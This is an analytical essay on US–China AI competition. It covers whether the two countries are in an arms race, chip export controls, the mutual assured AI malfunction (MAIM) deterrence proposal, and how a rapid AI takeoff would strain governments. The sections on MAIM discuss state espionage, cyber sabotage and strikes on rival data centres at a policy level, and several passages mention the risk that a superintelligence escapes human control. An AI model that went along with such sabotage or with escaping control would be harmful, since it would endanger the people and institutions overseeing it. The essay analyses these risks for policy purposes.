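Judging by the public record, the United States and China are not quite in an AI arms race. An arms race has three tests: the build-up must be military, reciprocal and driven by fear. American policy comes close to meeting them. Chinese policy meets them in some areas, especially the drive to make chips at home, but there is little sign that China is hurrying to reach AGI before the United States does.

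### What is Washington afraid of?

American politicians of both parties talk as though the race had started. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", and a Democratic senator, Maria Cantwell, who said "we want to win against China". The 2024 commission that called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI took the same view. In July 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan, which, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, treats victory as imperative for the United States and its allies. In September 2026, while playing down calls for a slowdown, President Trump used the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that the country would stay ahead of China (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Later that month he and Xi Jinping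 agreed to hold talks on AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation they had held with President Biden's senior officials came back to keeping China from winning. Such private remarks are better evidence of fear than slogans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by a journalist who also co-wrote an academic paper on the subject, links this fear to ideas that spread in Washington after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would dominate for good. Biden's officials also acted on the fear in October 2022, when they restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, even though American companies earned a great deal from selling both.

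Trump's officials have been more divided. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction, though that was before AI research automation rose sharply in 2026. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said winning would mean a world that "runs on the American technology stack". A government with that goal is competing for customers, and the fear of losing customers doesn't drive an arms race.

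### Is the build-up military?

The strongest evidence on the American side is a strategy memo issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth takes an "AI arms race" as given. He orders the armed forces to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of public release and give three million soldiers and civilian staff access to them. One of seven priority projects will develop AI agents to help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target. Another is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law.

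Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to do what its developers intend. If Hegseth uses the word in that sense, he is openly trading safety for speed, the trade-off that Armstrong and colleagues modelled.

But the unclassified memo never mentions China. Hegseth refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy", cites no foreign programme, and says that innovation by American companies is fuelling the race. The classified annexes may be more specific. Judging by the published text, the Pentagon is trying to keep up with Silicon Valley at least as much as with the Chinese army, and it could have ordered much the same build-up even if China had no military AI. In that case, the two countries would be modernising in parallel instead of engaging in an arms race.

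The spending figures are old and incomplete. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year, but the 2024 figure was only about 0.2 percent of the department's total request. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts private investment in American AI that year at more than $109 billion. Armed forces can use much of what that money produces, but none of the investment appears in their budgets.

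China's published defence budget doesn't show how much goes to AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. But Scale AI sold AI services to the Pentagon and had won a $249 million deal in 2022. Segal describes a Chinese policy of "military-civil fusion", which speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI from civilian developers to the armed forces. Under this policy, a large military effort could look like ordinary industrial spending. However, the policy is about a decade old, so it can't be a response to the American plans of 2025 and 2026.

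Some American decisions don't fit an all-out race. When Anthropic tried to restrict how the armed forces used its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even though its Claude model was supporting operations in Iran. A department that cared only about speed would have avoided a fight with one of its best suppliers. Yet the National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's technology, so in this case at least, military need prevailed over the dispute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that senior officials there wanted the company's Mythos model to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems, and that tests were under way to see how well it could break into protected foreign networks.

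Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the level of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. American physicists stopped publishing their work on nuclear fission during the Second World War, whereas Chinese companies publish technical reports and let anyone download most of their leading models. China has shown signs of greater caution. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States for security reasons. But if China believed its open models held the key to lasting dominance, it would surely withdraw them first.

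### What does Beijing want from AI?

China's main AI strategy, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, is mostly about getting people to use the technology. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay on Chinese industrial policy, reports that the plan sets a target of 70 percent "deep integration" of AI in six key areas by 2027, and 90 percent by 2030. The plan came out a month after Washington's "Winning the Race", but it doesn't mention the United States or competition, and Transformer's article adds that it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence either. China's economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which a country can benefit from without being the first to have them.

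Chinese companies seem to have similar priorities. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan says they compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. They get more out of limited compute, for example by storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Their open models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Several Chinese firms are preparing to mass-produce humanoid robots. Meanwhile, Chan notes that four American companies had announced about $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, much of it in the hope of creating AGI.

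Chan's contrast is useful, but it doesn't show that China will stay out of a race to AGI. Chinese companies try to use less compute partly because American export controls limit their supply, and they might build much larger data centres if they could get the chips. Efficiency improvements also drive the software feedback loop, so if AI took over the work of making them, a Chinese company could begin a takeoff without having planned one.

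Some Chinese executives do want AGI. Chan names Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba. According to American Affairs, the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu have also made AGI their explicit mission and expect to reach it by scaling up language models, much as their American competitors do. But these Chinese companies have far fewer resources. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think true AGI will need a body to learn about the physical world. If they are right, China's investment in robots is also an investment in AGI.

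The Chinese state spends heavily on AI but spreads the money widely. Its National AI Industry Investment Fund started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and the Bank of China has announced plans for another 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion). Cities including Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou give AI companies vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting compute. Spreading money this way is sensible for helping hundreds of companies, but it is a poor way to build one superintelligence. A Chinese Manhattan Project would need to concentrate much of the country's best compute in one programme, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so.

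Beijing's attitude may be changing. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the previous plan. It commits the country to exploring "development paths" for general AI but doesn't choose one. On 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China analyst Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article may reflect only the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for a slowdown.

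Chinese developers are also talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post reports an impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. A leader who expects AGI to be very useful has reason to want it soon, but only one who also expects it to lead quickly to overwhelming power has reason to treat second place as a disaster. The *Qiushi* article suggests that some people in the Party now take the prospect of such power seriously. They might respond by seeking limits on AI or by trying to gain that power first.

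### Are the two countries reacting to each other over chips?

The case for a reciprocal race is strongest in chips, where the two countries face a security dilemma. The United States restricts China's access to chips to slow Chinese AI, and China responds by building its own chip industry. Beijing's city government, for example, refunds 40 percent of the cost of compute that runs on Chinese chips but only 30 percent if the chips are foreign. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes an escalation in which tighter American controls leave China with few options and lead it to seek leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

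However, American policy has been inconsistent. In 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 AI chip to China. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) recounts that this angered national security experts in the same year that the White House promised to win the race. The administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200, with conditions. Rendall and colleagues take these decisions as a sign that the government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race.

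Relaxing the controls on chip sales to China makes most sense if the officials in charge expect a long commercial contest. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own, which would make selling chips the way for America to win. But selling chips would be a strange strategy in a race to AGI, because the buyer can use them to train a rival model, and governments in arms races don't normally sell each other the means of making weapons.

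Even more surprisingly, when Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, China limited imports of the chip to protect its own chipmakers. It accepted slower AI progress in return for less dependence on a rival. A government in a hurry to build AGI would have bought every H200 it could, since Chinese companies are short of compute now and domestic chips will take years to catch up. China's choice suggests that Beijing does fear the United States, but that it most fears being cut off from American chips.

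### How far behind are Chinese models?

Recent estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models seem to conflict, which matters because a close contest would give both governments more reason to hurry. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, on how far Chinese models trailed American ones in performance up to June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a lower figure in October. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

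| Period | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Average over the year before mid-2026 | 10 to 15% |
| May 2026 | 9% |
| June 2026 | 6% |
| October 2026 | About 3% |
| November 2026 | Up to nine months |

These numbers can all be right, because the gap in scores can shrink while the gap in time stays the same. Suppose that Chinese models follow the same path as American ones, nine months later, on a test with a maximum score of 100. Early on, the American model might score 60 and the Chinese one 50, a gap of 17 percent. Once both have nearly mastered the test, they might score 97 and 94, a gap of 3 percent. Nine months is also within the range Dario Amodei gave for DeepSeek in January 2025, so a lag of that size would mean that little had changed in nearly two years.

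The percentages may also make Chinese developers look more capable than they are. Some of them have trained their models on the answers of American models, a method known as distillation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large-scale attempts to distil their models, and Ahmed lists a crackdown on the practice among the reasons Chinese developers may fall behind. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of their success, because their technical reports describe real innovations that American AI leaders have recognised.

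The gap in computing power matters more if a takeoff is near. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips and China had about 15 percent, according to Segal. With equally good models and the same share of chips for research, American developers could run about five times as many AI researchers as Chinese developers. China might look close behind on public tests and still fall far behind once AI did most of the research. Looking only at the 3 percent gap would lead the American government to worry too much about being overtaken and the Chinese government to worry too little about falling behind.

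### Who promotes the idea of a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argues that the idea of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* includes a version of this argument in which the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* likewise calls the story of a race between the two countries "powerful, yet misleading".

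*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 follow-up paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines how technology companies have spread the story. Transformer's article, which draws on the paper, reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would "let China take the lead on AI".

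Companies have used the idea of an arms race to support opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States must stay ahead of China and therefore wants tighter controls on chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Officials should be wary of an argument that companies can use to support whatever they already wanted. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race framing a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage.

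Critics have shown that many people profit from the story of an AI race with China, but that doesn't make it false. Some of the people who warned about China sincerely believed it, as Transformer's article accepts. Those on the other side of the debate have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips if officials stop worrying about China, and Chinese officials have an obvious reason to present their programme as peaceful. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for research groups that shaped Biden's chip policy. Direct evidence of what China builds, buys and funds is a better guide to whether there is a race than the motives of the people describing it.

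Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is also too strong if it covers every kind of competition. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030 and to build a "first-mover advantage". American officials therefore had evidence that China was competing in AI. They were wrong only if they read the plan as an effort to build superintelligence, which few people in either government were thinking about at the time.

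### Could Beijing be hiding its intentions?

A government that wanted to reach superintelligence first might not mention it in its public plans. An American Affairs essay arguing that the United States should compete harder says there is no reason to take Chinese documents at face value, and it cites new reasons to think that Party officials are taking superintelligence seriously. But it concludes that China's central government hasn't settled on a single approach to AI, and it raises the question of why Chinese documents don't mention a race for dominance if Beijing thinks it is in one.

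China could be racing in secret, but it probably isn't. It announced its goal of leading the world in AI when it was much further behind, so hiding its ambitions now would be a change. More importantly, some of the evidence doesn't depend on what officials say. Beijing could easily write a misleading plan, but it gave up computing power when it limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. It would also struggle to hide moving the country's best chips to a single project, because thousands of engineers and many competing companies would notice.

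A small project would be easier to hide, and it might become dangerous if better algorithms greatly reduced the compute needed for AGI. The absence of a visible Chinese race is therefore good evidence that China isn't racing now, but much weaker evidence that it won't start within the next two years. American intelligence agencies should watch for Beijing taking control of the largest data centres, ordering companies to stop releasing open models, or suddenly buying all the foreign chips it can get. Any one of these could have an innocent explanation, but together they would be hard to explain without a race.

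### How can a false belief start a real race?

In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviets had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted about how quickly his factories were producing rockets. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 of these missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was already ahead.

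The correction came too late to stop the build-up. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s. Khrushchev, who knew how weak his own force was, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up the difference. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The two countries had many other reasons to arm, but the false alarm helped to produce the Soviet arsenal that Americans had wrongly believed already existed.

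When DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, many American officials and commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", although according to American Affairs they overstated its technical advances. As with the missile gap, a rival's real achievement led people to imagine a much larger programme behind it.

A government can then mistake the effects of its own policy for proof that the policy was right. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China is racing to AGI. The official also thinks China is 90 percent likely to invest heavily in its own chips if it is racing, but only 30 percent likely if it isn't. If China invests, the official should raise the estimate that it is racing to 75 percent. But if American export controls have already cut off China's supply, China needs its own chips whether or not it is racing. If it is 90 percent likely to invest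 in both cases, the investment is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 50 percent. An official who forgets about the export controls will be too alarmed and may call for tighter ones.

Chinese officials could make the same mistake. They can read Hegseth's memo and the first line of the AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, but they can't easily tell how much of this language is meant for voters, contractors or Congress. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race becomes widely accepted, even if China isn't racing now.

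Talk of a race can also weaken the people in each country who argue for restraint. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its plan. One Chinese participant there said the plan's opening made things very hard for people in China who were trying to promote safety guardrails. In Washington, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026 for appearing with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American approach risks conflict with China and the loss of any shared framework for AI safety.

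One remark at a conference is weak evidence about Chinese politics, and the people it described haven't obviously lost the argument. More than a year later, the Party's own journal could still publish a warning about an intelligence explosion, and China has not concentrated its compute or closed its models. So Washington can still affect which side prevails in Beijing.

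## Would a state attack or sabotage a rival's AI programme?

Rival states will probably spy on each other's AI programmes and may quietly sabotage them. An open attack on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres is unlikely. A rapid takeoff would make such an attack more tempting, because a state that expected to fall too far behind to catch up within months would have to act soon or lose the chance.

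### Why might a state attack early?

Writers since Thucydides have blamed wars on one state's fear of another's growing power. Political scientists trace many such wars to a commitment problem, which James Fearon set out in a 1995 article. A rising state may sincerely promise not to abuse its future power, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it has the power.

Suppose states A and B each get half of something worth 100. A expects its share to fall to 10 once B completes a takeoff. If A attacked and stopped the takeoff, it would keep its share of 50 but would lose 20 by attacking, which leaves 30. Both states would be better off with a deal that gave A 35 permanently and B the other 65 than with an attack. But after the takeoff B could cut A's share to 10 without fear, so A can't rely on the deal.

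| What A does | What A can expect |
|---|---|
| Waits | 10 |
| Makes an attack that is certain to work | 30 |
| Makes an attack with a 50% chance of working | 10 |
| Makes an attack that is certain to work but has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war, which would cost A 1,000 | 10 |

A fairly small risk that an attack would lead to nuclear war removes a state's reason to attack, unless it thinks its rival's dominance would be as bad as a nuclear war. In that case, waiting looks disastrous too.

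When a rival grows slowly, a state can put off deciding whether to attack for years and hope that the growth stops. An AI takeoff could turn a rival's lead of months into one of years, so each month of waiting would be more dangerous than the last. The rival's promises would do little to reassure the state. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that Russia, for example, would believe American assurances that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

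### What is mutual assured AI malfunction?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang proposed using this danger as a deterrent. They predicted that if any state bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A state that expected this would have less reason to try. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

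A worried state would begin with espionage. It could then move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, finally, threats against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival chances to back down and shows whether milder measures are enough. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, most AI companies have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

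To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss which projects they would find intolerable, make clear how they would escalate, and accept inspections. They say states should also avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as a route to agreement, since wary rivals wouldn't accept a voluntary halt without some way to catch and stop cheats.

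The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Mutual assured destruction discouraged a first strike because the victim could always retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on states being ready to strike first. Mazarr therefore says in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope states will need MAIM for only some years, until they can move to something easier to verify.

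Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. The prediction could be right even if the recommendation is bad, because states might sabotage each other's projects without making anyone safer.

### Could a rival see the red line?

Deterrence needs a red line that both sides understand, and the state making the threat has to notice when its rival crosses it. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at a huge fleet of AI systems that design the next generation without human help.

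AI companies are approaching that line gradually. The share of research work that Anthropic leaves largely to AI rose sharply in 2026, but it would be hard to name the month when a foreign government should have been alarmed. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing", because a state can advance in steps each too small to justify an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the line comes dangerously late. Once AI can do all the research, a rival may have little time to respond. A company could also approach the line unintentionally, since a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too.

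Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They also argue that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a blackout, whereas a foreign government might not notice that a company had handed its research over to AI, especially if the company kept the model in-house.

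AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise warns that tracking a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. These proponents expect the threat of sabotage to help states gain the right to inspect one another's projects. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't easily threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and it needs inspections to detect one.

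Even fairly good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has crossed the line, and that intelligence agencies would detect a real crossing 90 percent of the time but raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was none. Only about a third of alarms would then be real. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in their critique for RAND.

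Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. The uncertainty would exist without MAIM, but a government that had publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects would be under more pressure to act on a doubtful alarm, because doing nothing would weaken its later threats. Inspections would help, as might the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026.

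MIRI proposes earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering large amounts of compute in data centres. Other states could monitor these limits more easily and would have more time to respond. But the limits would also delay useful AI, so governments would probably resist them more.

### Would the threat be credible, and would sabotage work?

A state also has to convince its rival that it is able and willing to carry out the threat. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that fear of retaliation might deter the saboteur. In 2018 the Trump administration declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than such a strike.

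Cyberattacks are easier to deny than missile strikes, but they may achieve less. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. After an attack, a company could repair its systems and resume training from an earlier copy of its model. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. To threaten more than a delay, a state might have to attack things outside the AI programme, which would make escalation more likely.

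Sabotage could be worthwhile even if it only delayed a rival. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the think tank IAPS points out that the gap between two countries' capabilities matters more than which of them crosses some threshold a week earlier. If China were six months behind, sabotage that delayed American developers by six months would let it catch up. The United States could then do the same to China and reopen the gap. Shared dangers might give both countries a reason to stop. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study that models the race as a game, finds that growing risks such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

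Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that even an effective threat would make a government stop. If it halts its programme to avoid sabotage, it loses roughly what the sabotage would have destroyed, so it might as well take the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can aim their threats at especially risky methods, such as fully automated AI research. A government could then give up those methods and keep the rest of its AI industry. This is a good answer in principle, but it requires rivals to tell forbidden research from permitted research, which again depends on how much they can see of each other's programmes.

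MAIM therefore looks more likely to produce repeated, limited sabotage than a stable halt. The sabotage could gain some time, but each attack might lead to a larger one.

### When would leaders risk an attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three ways fear of a rival's progress could lead to war, and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes the four factors in their analysis: how power is expected to shift, how well an attack would prevent the shift, what the attack would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they expect these to come quickly and last.

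Nuclear weapons make attacking a rival much more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Training an AI model is a normal commercial activity, and a government would struggle to explain to its public why stopping it was worth risking a nuclear war.

Doubt about AI's power also discourages an attack. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, as many technologies have, a state that is behind can expect to have time to catch up.

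These restraints could weaken in a takeoff. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think leaders would be most likely to take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. States with weak AI industries might be more dangerous than China. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

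Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what the technology could do, while a state without it would have to act on a prediction. The leading state might also hope that its AI would protect it from retaliation. American officials who worry about a Chinese attack on their data centres should therefore also consider what a future American president might do to keep a lead.

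Data centres are already targets in war. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran was already fighting the United States, and neither host country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether China or the United States would start a war over AI.

Clark sees a dilemma in these findings. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare, but could also make them more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant is a poor solution, because they would then learn this from events and might have only weeks to think about it. They also need to understand that a rival, or they themselves, could lose control of a superintelligence, which is one of the best reasons for both sides to hold back.

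### Should data centres be easier or harder to attack?

Under MAIM, each side's AI projects have to stay vulnerable so that the other can stop them. Several RAND researchers recommend the opposite. Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersed, fortified data centres with spare capacity, so that a rival would gain less by attacking. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry. Mazarr would add formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI programmes, although he accepts that promises alone wouldn't create enough trust.

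The disagreement is largely about how takeoff would unfold. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country suddenly gains the power to dominate. If so, states have little need to stop each other's projects, and protecting data centres makes everyone safer. But if a software explosion could produce a decisive lead in months, a rival that saw a data centre being fortified might take it as a last warning and attack before the work was finished.

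A sudden takeoff is plausible enough that governments cannot safely rely on the gradual one Mazarr describes. But the difficulties with red lines and visibility are serious, so leaving data centres exposed to attack is also risky. A state could reduce both dangers by protecting its data centres while letting inspectors see what they are for.

### Why does Taiwan matter?

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. A Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off much of the supply to American AI companies without an attack on American soil. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

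China would lose less from a disruption to Taiwan's chip production because American export controls already keep many of the best chips out of its hands. It still has reasons to want Taiwan's factories intact. According to Lawfare, China is rapidly expanding its own chip production, but with mixed success. As Chinese factories improve, Taiwan's importance to the chip industry will protect the island less.

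Cutting off chips would be a slow way to stop a takeoff. The world's stock of AI chips has been doubling about once a year, so a blockade that stopped all new production for a year would leave American companies with roughly half the chips they would otherwise have. Their existing data centres would keep running, and AI might finish improving its own software in the meantime. China would therefore have to act well before a takeoff, when its leaders would know least about whether one was coming.

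A war over Taiwan could also begin for reasons unrelated to AI. The United States already tries to deter an invasion, and MIRI uses this US policy as an example of a threat with an implicit red line. A blockade that China tightened gradually would be harder to recognise as crossing that line than a large landing. If both governments believed that a takeoff was near, Washington would have more reason to break the blockade quickly, and Beijing more reason to keep it in place.

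## What pressures would a rapid takeoff put on a government?

A rapid takeoff would put a government under severe pressure even if no rival attacked it. Officials would have to regulate a technology that changed faster than they could write rules, and they would rely on the companies that built it for information. They might also face mass unemployment, generals who wanted to hand decisions to AI, and companies powerful enough to ignore them.

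### Time: laws that arrive too late

Congress can take several years to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks AI could go from "an amusing toy" to matching a country full of geniuses in that time.

Suppose that AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person a week, and that the length of these tasks doubles every four months, roughly the pace of early 2026. After an accident, a minister orders a law requiring developers to test new models. The government takes two years to draft and pass it.

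| Month | Progress of the law | Longest task for AI if the pace stays the same | Longest task if doubling takes two months from the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minister orders a draft | 1 week | 1 week |
| 6 | Officials consult companies | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 12 | Bill reaches parliament | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 18 | Committee amends the bill | 23 weeks | 64 weeks |
| 24 | Bill becomes law | 64 weeks | 512 weeks |

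The officials wrote the bill for AI that could do two months of work unaided. By the time it becomes law, AI can do more than a year of work, or about ten years if AI research has sped up. Tests designed for the earlier models could easily miss what makes the later ones dangerous.

Starting earlier helps less than it seems to, because people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem Amodei calls the Collingridge dilemma. This is why Anthropic, which Amodei runs, at first supported only laws requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, but worried that the first government actions were at least a year behind.

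Governments can move much faster in an emergency. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note in *AI National Security Scenarios* that the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine suddenly made drastic policies acceptable. But a government that acts this fast skips the consultation and debate that would normally catch its mistakes.

### Information: officials may be the last to know

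Frontier companies often keep their newest models in-house for a time. At the slower pace in the table, if officials learn about a model six months late, AI is almost three times as capable as they think. At the faster pace, it is eight times as capable.

Governments also have to decide whether to believe what a company tells them. A company that wants public money has a reason to exaggerate its progress, and one that fears regulation has a reason to play it down. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise built around this problem. Participants first heard that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI already and asked for government support. The participants had to judge both claims before recommending anything.

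European officials had similar trouble in exercises involving a much less powerful model. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no reliable way to assess the model, so they depended on whatever its developer chose to share. They also spent time arguing about whether the attacks were a national crisis.

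### Ownership: partnership, licensing or a national project?

A government that wanted to influence a takeoff would have to get that influence from the private companies that own the models. It could partner with them, license what they build, or take over the work in a national project.

Partnership is the easiest to start. Predd and colleagues' participants considered investing in AI companies, relaxing energy rules for them, and giving them access to sensitive or even classified data. Shamir and colleagues add that public funding and government contracts would give a state leverage to demand information. Researchers could stay in their jobs, and several companies could keep competing, so no one organisation would control everything. But a government that has invested in a company may be reluctant to restrain it. In the European exercise, the state had publicly backed FlowGPT's developer,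 and acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset.

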